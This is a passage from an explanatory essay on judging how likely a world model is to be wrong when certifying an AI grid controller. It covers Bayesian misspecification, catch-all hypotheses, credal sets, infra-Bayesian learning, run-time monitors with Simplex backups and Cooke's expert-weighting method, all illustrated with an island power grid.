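per observation. Even a slightly closer candidate therefore ends up with nearly all the probability. The theorem requires independent observations, enough prior probability near the closest candidate, and a collection of candidates that is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough.

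### A surge that no candidate explains

Suppose the island has four villages, and the grid can cope with a surge in demand from any three of them on the same evening, but not from all four. The engineers have three candidate models. In each model, the villages surge independently, with the same probability every evening, which is 1% in the first model, 2% in the second and 3% in the third. In reality, the probability depends on whether there is football on television, which none of the models includes. Football is on about one evening in ten, and each village then has an 11% chance of a surge, compared with 1% on other evenings.

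Each village surges on an average of 2% of evenings. Ten years of records cover 14,600 village-evenings and should contain about 292 surges. That count favours the 2% model over the 3% model by about two trillion to one, and over the 1% model by far more. Engineers who began with equal priors will be practically certain of the 2% model. Under that model, the chance of a blackout is $0.02^4$ per evening, or about 0.6 in 10,000 a year, which is within the islanders' limit of 1 in 10,000, but the true risk is about 53 in 10,000 a year.

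A cautious guardrail like that of Cohen and colleagues would not help, because even under the 3% model the risk is only about 3 in 10,000. More records of the same kind would not help either, since they would only make the posterior more certain.

Over ten years, the 2% model predicts about 9 cases of two villages surging on the same evening, while the true average is about 28. The records include these coincidences, but the likelihood of each candidate depends only on the total number of surges, so they don't affect the posterior. If the candidates had included a model that accounted for the football, it would typically have beaten the 2% model by about a million to one.

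The closest candidate in relative entropy can be this wrong about blackouts because relative entropy is an average over all evenings. Surges in all four villages account for less than 2% of the divergence between the truth and the 2% model. A false model can also be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the correct average relationship between two quantities. Like the adequacy of a single model, the usefulness of the posterior depends on the question.

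### More candidates, worse predictions

The posterior may not even settle on the best candidate in a reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, used Bayesian inference to predict one quantity from up to 50 inputs, only four of which mattered. All the candidates were linear models that assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In the data, about half the points lay exactly at zero with no noise, and the rest had twice the average noise variance. Every candidate was therefore false, but the best one still had the correct relationship between inputs and output and the correct average error.

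The program did very well when the noise was constant. With the noiseless points included, it chose models with too many inputs, predicted badly, and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with a great deal of data. Raising the number of available inputs from 50 to 100 made no difference when the noise assumption was right, but slowed recovery considerably when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs the program would never recover.

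A weighted mixture of false models can give the data a higher probability than any single candidate does, so the posterior need not concentrate on the best candidate. The proposed remedy, SafeBayes, raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. In one example the power was about 0.4. Choosing the power by ordinary Bayesian means gave a value close to 1 and did not solve the problem. SafeBayes instead chooses it by testing how well single models drawn at random from the posterior predict the next observation.

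Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. But the experiment undermines the idea that a longer list of candidate models is always safer.

### Something else

The engineers might hope to calculate the chance that their list is too short. If they gave the listed models a total prior of 1, the answer is zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose instead that they reserve a prior $\tau$ for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Let $L$ be the average likelihood of the data under the listed models and $\ell$ their likelihood under the catch-all. Then

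$$P(\text{something else} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\tau \ell}{\tau \ell + (1-\tau)L}.$$

The engineers can calculate $L$. To calculate $\ell$, they would have to know what the models they have not thought of predict.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how much a missing hypothesis can matter. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected with *Salmonella* if the kitchen takes precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes and all are positive. With equal priors on the two hypotheses, the probability that the kitchen takes no precautions is now 99.99997%. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors and uses the same five results, that probability drops to about 0.03%.

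If she had reserved 1% for "something else" at the start, the posterior probability of this catch-all would depend entirely on $\ell$, the probability of five positives under it. The posterior would rise to 98% if five positives were certain, or to 66% if each result were a coin toss, and it would fall to zero if five positives were impossible.

Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog Error Statistics reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Leonard Savage held that one can always complete a list of hypotheses with "something else", and that this is workable if one honestly thinks it improbable. George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Dennis Lindley replied that a posterior is always conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested, and that they can add new ones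 as they think of them. Lindley's position is consistent, and it suits a scientist who can revise a conclusion next year. But a regulator has to decide now whether to approve the grid controller, and "0.6 in 10,000 if the list is complete" leaves out the probability that the list is complete.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limit. They give the catch-all neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood, so the ratios between the listed hypotheses' probabilities are defined but the absolute probabilities are not. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages over many views of consciousness, has the same problem with a possible "Unknown Theory X", because it is unclear what probability to give the theory or what it would predict. For a safety bound, the engineers would also need the probability of a blackout under the catch-all, which is the same quantity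 that Ord and colleagues found hardest to estimate.

### A list of every computable model

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes a more ambitious reply, a prior over all computable hypotheses. Each hypothesis $H$ gets the prior $2^{-K(H)}$, where $K(H)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. When somebody thinks of the football theory, it already has a prior, and the engineers can use the old records to update its probability. The treatise concludes that this "formally" solves the problem of new hypotheses.

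However, no program can compute $K(H)$ for every $H$. Any usable approximation has to leave out programs that are too long or too slow, and one of those might be the program that correctly describes the world. The exact class is also incomplete, because an agent that uses the exact universal prior is not computable, so a world that contains such an agent is not among the computable worlds the agent considers.

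The prior also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure a theory's length. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bits, a theory's prior can change by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$. The effect on prediction is smaller. When the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, it makes at most a multiple of $K$ mistakes, so changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes. That limit is less reassuring if each mistake causes a blackout.

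For an agent that acts, the choice of language can matter indefinitely. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. They take any computable policy and add a theory that the world will behave normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but will never give it reward again if it deviates. A suitable choice of language, or reference machine, gives this theory a prior large enough to dominate the agent's choices. While the agent follows the policy, the theory makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of theories, so its weight never falls. If that weight is 99%, the agent will keep to the policy as long as it expects more than about 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

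The island's analogue is the theory that the grid collapses the first time the battery falls below 20%. That clause took 100 bits in the previous section, which gave the theory a tiny prior, but in another language it might take one bit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody then has to choose that machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can relieve the problem, for instance if the agent acts on a theory drawn at random from its posterior. On the island, that would mean running the battery down to see what happens, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is an evening without lights, but not if the harm is irreversible.

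Some Bayesian results hold without realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a Bayesian's total score never falls behind a candidate's by more than the logarithm of 1 over that candidate's prior. In the football example, the mixture of three models would lose at most 1.1 points to the 2% model over the whole ten years, but this doesn't ensure accurate predictions when the 2% model is wrong about blackouts. The existing optimality results for actions do assume realizability.

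### Widening the set

The other strategy is to make the model so permissive that it ought to contain the truth, and have the verifier check the worst case, instead of relying on a probability that the list of candidate models is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, because they doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. Their world model would list the behaviours open to each person without giving them probabilities, and the verifier would have to check every one. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it expresses Knightian uncertainty. In a 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple called for a modelling language that could combine nondeterminism with ordinary probabilities.

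If the model allows every household to turn on its oven at any time, it covers any oven use caused by football. But it also includes an evening when every oven on the island is on at once, so the controller can be certified only if the grid can handle that load.

A credal set can be less extreme. Suppose the engineers keep the 2% model but allow a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each evening's probability to go anywhere. The set then contains every distribution

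$$(1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon R,$$

where $Q$ is the 2% model and $R$ is any distribution at all. In the worst case, $R$ puts all its probability on a surge in all four villages.

| $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case risk of a blackout within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.042% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
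| 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 8 | Nearly 100% |

The controller fails the islanders' 0.01% limit as soon as $\varepsilon$ is much above 1 in 10 million, but $\varepsilon$ has to be about 1 in 8 for the set to contain the true distribution. A mixture of this kind can't lower any probability by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$, and the true chance of a given village surging alone is 1.65%, about an eighth lower than the 1.88% the 2% model gives. A set large enough to include the football therefore gives a useless worst-case bound.

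Dropping only the assumption of independence weakens the guarantee just as much. The set of all distributions in which each village surges on 2% of evenings contains the true distribution, but it also contains one in which the four villages always surge together. Under that distribution, a blackout within the year is 99.9% likely.

A set designed around the real cause would do much better. The engineers could allow for a shared event that happens on at most one evening in ten and raises each village's chance of a surge from at most 1% to at most 11%. The worst case would then be the true risk of 53 in 10,000, and the verifier would rightly refuse the certificate. But somebody has to suspect that the villages share a cause before the engineers can write down that set. The intervals that engineers build from samples have the same limitation.

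### Deriving the set from physics

A world model at level 4 of the scale comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. This means that the model has a corresponding transition for anything the detailed system can do.

Suppose that, in the detailed description, the island's battery loses between 8 and 12 percentage points of charge an hour while discharging. The world model records only whether the charge is in the band 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60% and so on. A battery that starts in the 40–60% band will have between 28% and 52% an hour later, so a sound model must allow it either to stay in its band or to drop to the one below. A model that always moved it down a band would be unsound, because a battery at 60% might still have 50% an hour later.

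In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the set of charges the battery can reach in an hour from charge $x$, let $a$ turn charges into bands, and let $g$ give the bands that the model allows next. The abstraction is sound if, for every $x$,

$$a(f(x)) \subseteq g(a(x)).$$

Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this condition for systems that involve chance. If the verifier now proves that no battery in the 40–60% band can be below 20% an hour later, the proof also holds for the detailed description. The model allows some impossible behaviour, such as a discharging battery that stays in the 40–60% band all day. This can make the verifier reject a safe controller, but not approve an unsafe one.

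Soundness therefore removes the errors that come from simplifying, as long as the detailed description is right. If the real battery has aged and loses 25 points an hour, the proof does not apply to it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to end the chain of descriptions at fundamental physics, which they argue is accurate enough wherever current AI systems operate. The specification would also require the system to stay within that domain. They expect this to take immense computation and suggest building models in layers, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. The laws of physics still leave open facts such as the battery's age, and they hardly limit who watches the football.

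Level 5 quantifies over every possible world, so it corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$ in the table. That leaves only specifications about the AI system's own outputs, and even these depend on some physics. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. A proof that the controller never sends a command above some limit is a proof about its program, and in some possible worlds a fault in the chip changes the command.

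### Learning with partial hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to combine wide sets with learning. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, described it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as a way to analyse learning algorithms when one can't assume that the environment is among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a credal set, so it can constrain some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. The agent learns which hypotheses hold and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward.

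Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions. In each round, an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis permits for the chosen action. Let $V^*$ be the best average reward that somebody who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against this adversary. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

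$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learner whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so its average shortfall per round tends to zero. Their result covers a special case in which the rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they have no efficient solution unless P = NP. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped to fund, covers broader problems, including hypotheses that make a prediction about only one recommended action in each situation.

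This weakens the realizability assumption. On the island, the hypothesis "each village surges on 2% of evenings" is true even though it leaves out football, and a learner can use it without knowing why surges coincide. But the regret bound compares the learner with the best guarantee that the true hypothesis allows, and that guarantee may be poor if the hypothesis permits all the villages to surge together. The bound also limits total losses over many rounds, so it can hold even if a disaster happens while the agent is still learning.

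*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms. One paid 1 point 30% of the time, and the other paid 1 point 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table assigned it a prior probability of either 99% or 1% and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

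| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage a badly wrong prior would have caused, but in mostly safe worlds its caution gave it about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's median regret. Every agent's hypotheses included both types of world, so the experiment tested a bad prior, not a missing model. The agent also handles only problems whose state doesn't change and that have finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

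Kosoy and Pathak's theorem likewise assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Partial hypotheses make this assumption easier to satisfy, but somebody still has to judge whether they are wide enough. If every hypothesis given to the island's controller assumes that at most 30% of the inverters disconnect when the voltage dips, the theorem guarantees nothing on an island where half of them disconnect.

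## Checking the world model during operation

The assumption that at most 30% of the island's inverters disconnect might be false for years without anyone noticing, but a single large voltage dip could reveal the error. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with what the grid does, and stop relying on the model when the two don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such checks for guaranteed-safe systems, and ARIA intends to fund work on them.

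A run-time monitor checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model. Disabling the AI system after an alarm is not always safe, so a backup controller has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in motion. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the 747, an earlier and simpler design. The island's backup could be a short list of rules that runs the diesel plant well above expected demand and holds the battery in reserve. It would burn more fuel than the AI controller, but engineers could verify it.

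This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Its certificate covers the controller, monitor and backup together, so the complex controller needs no safety proof of its own. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to build the proof. Before each command takes effect, a decision module calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the backup ran from then on. The command goes through if the backup could still keep the grid safe; otherwise the backup takes over immediately. A grid that starts in a recoverable state therefore remains in one.

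With this check, the model of what the complex controller does has to be right for only one interval at a time. But the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the backup work correctly, and the backup may have to run for a long time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by checking its planned commands at run time too, but this still requires a model to predict what those commands will do.

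### Comparing each step with the model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) uses a verified model of a bouncing ball to show that a proof about a model may not apply to a real system. The proof still succeeds if someone renames the file "car", but this doesn't make any car safer. Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives a monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. Most of the safety proof is finished before the system starts. The remaining premise is that the real system behaves as the model allows, and the monitor uses sensor readings to check this for the latest step.

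For the ball, let $x$ and $v$ be its height and velocity at one reading, $x^+$ and $v^+$ the values at the next, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The monitor's main condition is

$$2g(x^+ - x) = v^2 - (v^+)^2,$$

which means that the ball gains or loses no energy. A real ball loses some at every bounce, so the monitor would raise an alarm. The proof was valid, but it assumed a perfectly elastic ball.

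A similar monitor on the island would check the share of inverters that disconnect in each voltage dip against the 30% limit. This works well if small dips come first, because the monitor can then detect half the inverters disconnecting in a harmless dip before a large dip does any damage.

Whether the backup can recover after an alarm depends on what went wrong. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that the backup can recover from a bad command, because it can replace the command before it reaches the equipment. If the physical system departs from the model, the monitor detects this only from the effects. For that case, the paper proves that the system would have stayed safe within the model if the backup had acted when the violation began, but that moment has passed by the time the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm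 at the moment of collision is useless, so a car's monitor has to check the stopping distance.

### A sequential test

A probabilistic model seldom rules anything out, so a single surprising observation is not enough to reject it. The monitor has to accumulate evidence. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the world model gave to what happened at step $t$, given everything observed before, and let $q_t$ be the probability under an alternative model in which something has changed. The monitor keeps a running product of their ratios,

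$$L_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{q_t}{p_t},$$

and hands over to the backup as soon as $L_n \ge 1/\alpha$. This is Abraham Wald's sequential likelihood-ratio test, in its one-sided form.

If the world model is right, the expected value of each new ratio is at most 1, because $p_t$ cancels as it did in Cohen and colleagues' proof. The product is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor runs.

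If the alternative is right, $\ln L_n$ rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at each step. The unit is the nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the ratio by $e$, or about 2.7. The alarm requires $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats, so with a gain of $D$ nats per step the detection time is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D} = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{0.01} \approx 690 \text{ steps}$$

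for a gain of 0.01 nats per step. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same limit on false alarms, and certain to detect the change eventually, can be faster on average. Their proof assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution.

Suppose the island's monitor compares the measured frequency of the alternating current with the model's prediction once a second. If the model is right, the errors are normally distributed around zero. Under the alternative hypothesis, their average has shifted by a seventh of a standard deviation. An error of $z$ standard deviations adds about $0.14z - 0.01$ to $\ln L_n$. If the alternative is true, this averages about 0.01 nats per reading, and the alarm comes after 11.5 minutes on average, although in about one case in twenty it takes more than twice as long. Lowering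 $\alpha$ to one in a million only doubles the average time.

### What can happen before the alarm

The false-alarm level $\alpha$ is calculated on the assumption that the world model is right. The risk when the model is wrong depends on how much harm the system can do before the alarm. If the change gives the grid a chance $h$ of a blackout at each step, the chance of a blackout before the handover is at most about

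$$h \cdot \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

The risk before the handover can be very small. Suppose the shift in frequency comes from a fault that would cause between four and five blackouts a year. Over 11.5 minutes, the chance of a blackout is about 1 in 10,000. The engineers no longer have to judge in advance how likely this fault is, because they can bound the damage it does before the handover even if it is certain to occur.

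That calculation spreads the blackouts evenly over the year. If the fault makes a blackout likely within seconds, as a chain of disconnecting inverters might, collecting 690 readings takes far too long. More frequent readings help only if each one adds new information.

The football evenings of the previous section are a harder case. The engineers' model assumed that each village surged independently on 2% of evenings, but football made the surges coincide. A monitor whose alternative is the correct football model gains about 0.0038 nats of evidence per evening, so its alarm takes about 1,800 evenings, or nearly five years. The chance of a blackout during that time is about 2.6%, roughly fifty times what the islanders' limit allows. Monitoring is still worthwhile, since the risk over thirty years would be about 15% without it, but it does not make the original certificate valid.

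The monitor also works only because the engineers thought of football when they chose the alternative. Suppose their alternative had been that each village surges independently on 3% of evenings. The test would then respond only to the total number of surges, which matches the 2% model, so $\ln L_n$ would fall on average every evening. The monitor would probably run for decades without an alarm, and the engineers might take the lack of alarms as evidence that the model was right.

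### Changes that come late

In these examples the model is wrong from the first step. If the model is right for a while and then becomes wrong, the simple test responds slowly because it has accumulated evidence in the model's favour. In the frequency example, $\ln L_n$ falls by about 860 during one normal day. If the shift begins the next morning, $\ln L_n$ takes roughly another day just to return to its starting value.

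*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this with a betting scheme. $L_n$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the world model at odds that are fair if the model is right. The scheme divides the unit among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each step. Their total still cannot grow on average while the model is right, so the false-alarm limit holds. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing and only has to make up for a small initial share. For a change after $t$ steps, this takes about $\ln t$ extra nats of evidence, instead of an amount proportional to $t$.

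They tested the method on a stream of photographs that suddenly became corrupted, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the signal. After 8,000 clean images, their monitor typically needed 51 corrupted ones to raise the alarm, while an earlier method needed 245. They also proved that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below $\alpha$, the delay in detecting a change around step $t$ must grow in proportion to $\ln(t/\alpha)/D$. For the frequency monitor after a year of normal operation, that expression is about 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes.

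Engineers can avoid this growth by limiting the rate of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one, as *E-detectors* (2022) does. Such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is perfect. On the island, a false alarm would use some diesel, which seems reasonable in exchange for a shorter delay.

### Monitoring a learned world model

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) monitor robots whose world models are neural networks. The network compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state for each action. A second network gives each state a safety value, which is negative if the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. When the value of the predicted next state falls to a threshold, a safety policy takes over. If the world model predicts safer states than actually occur, the policy takes over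 too late.

Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the network infers from the next observation. They use recent distances to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction. The radius grows after an error larger than its current value and can shrink otherwise. The robot then acts on the lowest safety value found in the ball instead of the value at its centre.

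Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three other safety filters. LatentSafe makes no adjustment for model error. UNISafe treats states as unsafe when an ensemble of predictors disagrees about them, and ACoFi adjusts the threshold when the safety values are inconsistent with each other. The first task was to steer a simulated car through a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. With each of the three baselines, the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble's predictors still agreed, so they were "confidently wrong", and the safety values also stayed consistent. The distance between prediction and observation rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

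In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary model error, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods'. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its observations, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures in those conditions, but it often stalled without finishing the task.

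In the third task, a real robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Across 480 runs, the researchers replayed recorded throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented. With delayed observations, the best baseline prevented half as many failures as the new filter. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while the other two baselines prevented few.

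These are good results, but Cao and Bansal state that the method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball. With the settings for the real arm, the limit is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks as the trajectory gets longer, and it holds for at least 75% of trajectories. The theorem also requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which a change in the world can violate. It does not give a probability of failure, so it cannot supply the model doubt for a certificate.

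Detecting an error does not ensure recovery from it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Domberg and Schildbach used gaps between a world model's predictions and observations to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. The experiment did not establish that every alarm came early enough for a backup to help. Wang and colleagues add that a delayed sensor or a command that was never carried out can also cause such a gap. Engineers who attribute every gap to the world model may therefore correct the wrong part.

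### From alarms to a probability

A regulator might prefer a current estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong to an alarm that is either on or off. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to produce one. Each assumption behind a proof gets its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates. If the island's proof needs both the inverter limit and a limit on the transformer's temperature, and the monitors' estimates are 99% and 98%, multiplying them gives a 97% chance that the guarantee applies. In tests on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimates were better calibrated than those of the individual monitors, and they predicted safety violations.

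Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. More importantly, the monitors need calibration against cases where it is known whether each assumption held. Checking that a reported 99.99% is right would take tens of thousands of such cases. The method also covers only the listed assumptions.

### Errors that appear only in the catastrophe

Some errors have no effect on ordinary operation. Suppose the model is right about everything except the probability of a blackout, which is a hundred times higher than it predicts. Hours without a blackout are slightly less likely under the correct model, so they count as weak evidence for the wrong one. A blackout multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100. With $\alpha$ at 1 in 1,000, the monitor raises the alarm only when the ratio reaches 1,000, which takes at least two blackouts.

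No setting of the test gives a warning before the first blackout, though the engineers could hand over after it if they accepted more false alarms. If the harm is irreversible, a monitor is useful only for errors that show up in something harmless first, and somebody has to judge whether the dangerous errors do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and requiring a new verification before it continues. This limits the time at risk, but harm can still occur without warning in the first period.

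A timely alarm doesn't help if the backup fails for the same reason as the controller. Suppose the engineers verified the island's backup assuming that at most 30% of the inverters disconnect. If half of them do, the monitor correctly rejects the world model but switches to backup rules that hold too little power in reserve. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. Cao and Bansal's safety policy lacks this independence because they trained it inside the world model whose errors it has to correct.

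Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a backup with a narrower specification and its own world model, based on weaker assumptions. The island's backup might only have to keep the hospital and the water pumps running, whatever share of the inverters disconnects. This narrower guarantee is much easier to prove, and a model with weaker assumptions is less likely to be wrong. But the engineers still need to estimate the probability that the backup's model is inadequate, and the monitor cannot provide that estimate because the backup has hardly ever run.

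## Judging model doubt from experts, track records and AI systems

The regulator has to ask people who know the grid how likely it is that the island's backup model is inadequate, because nobody can look that probability up. To elicit it, an analyst can offer an engineer a choice of two imaginary bets. Both pay £100, one if a thorough investigation finds the model inadequate and the other if the engineer draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, five of which are red. If the engineer prefers the urn, the analyst removes red balls until the bets seem equally attractive. If that happens when one red ball is left, the engineer's model doubt is 1 in 100.

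For a quantity, such as the share of inverters that disconnect, the analyst usually asks the engineer for three values. The engineer should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of lying below them. The question has to be precise, so *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing an experiment that would settle the answer, even if nobody could carry it out. For the inverters, the experiment would be to lower the voltage across the whole island and count how many disconnect.

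### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in his 1991 book, tests experts before using their answers. The experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas.

An expert's three values divide the possible answers to each seed question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these probabilities $p_k$, and let $s_k$ be the share of $N$ seed questions whose answers actually fell into bin $k$. The mismatch is

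$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score compares the expert's distributions with an even spread over the whole range of plausible values, and it is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges.

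Suppose two of the island's engineers answer ten seed questions about past voltage dips on other grids.

| | Wind engineer | Battery engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product of the scores | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% |

The battery engineer's ranges are narrower, but four of the ten answers fell outside them, when only one should have. If the wind engineer now gives a 10% chance that more than 30% of the island's inverters disconnect, and the battery engineer gives 2%, the weighted average is about 8%. With a larger panel, the analyst also gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the highest score on the seed questions.

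The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent. If all ten dips happened during the same storm, one surprise about that storm could push every answer into an outer bin. In Calleo's simulations of seeds with shared causes, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they carry no more information than about 15 independent ones, however many are added.

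The seed questions also have to resemble the question that matters. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used the classical model with seed questions about past changes in food prices. An economist's accuracy on ordinary price changes is weaker evidence of skill at judging a change with no precedent. The same problem arises when an engineer is asked about an AI controller that nobody has run yet.

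### Does weighting the experts help?

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 professional studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. Shared causes among the seed questions may explain some of those failures, but the record is still poor for people answering questions about their own field.

To compare performance weights with equal weights, they set the performance weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pooled answers on the rest. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about 1 in 5 million. They also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels differed far more in skill than the shuffled ones, so the differences between experts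 were not just luck.

The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. A safety regulator needs a guarantee that the ranges are wide enough more than it needs narrower ones. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison of 45 studies measured success with the same product of scores that sets the weights. Holding out some questions does not answer this objection.

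Cooke and colleagues also report a result that does not depend on those scores. A simple average of the experts' middle values was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the middle of the performance-weighted distribution. Most of that improvement comes from combining whole distributions, since combining them with equal weights achieved a ratio of 1.46. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their middle values was 533, while the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

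### Checking a very small probability

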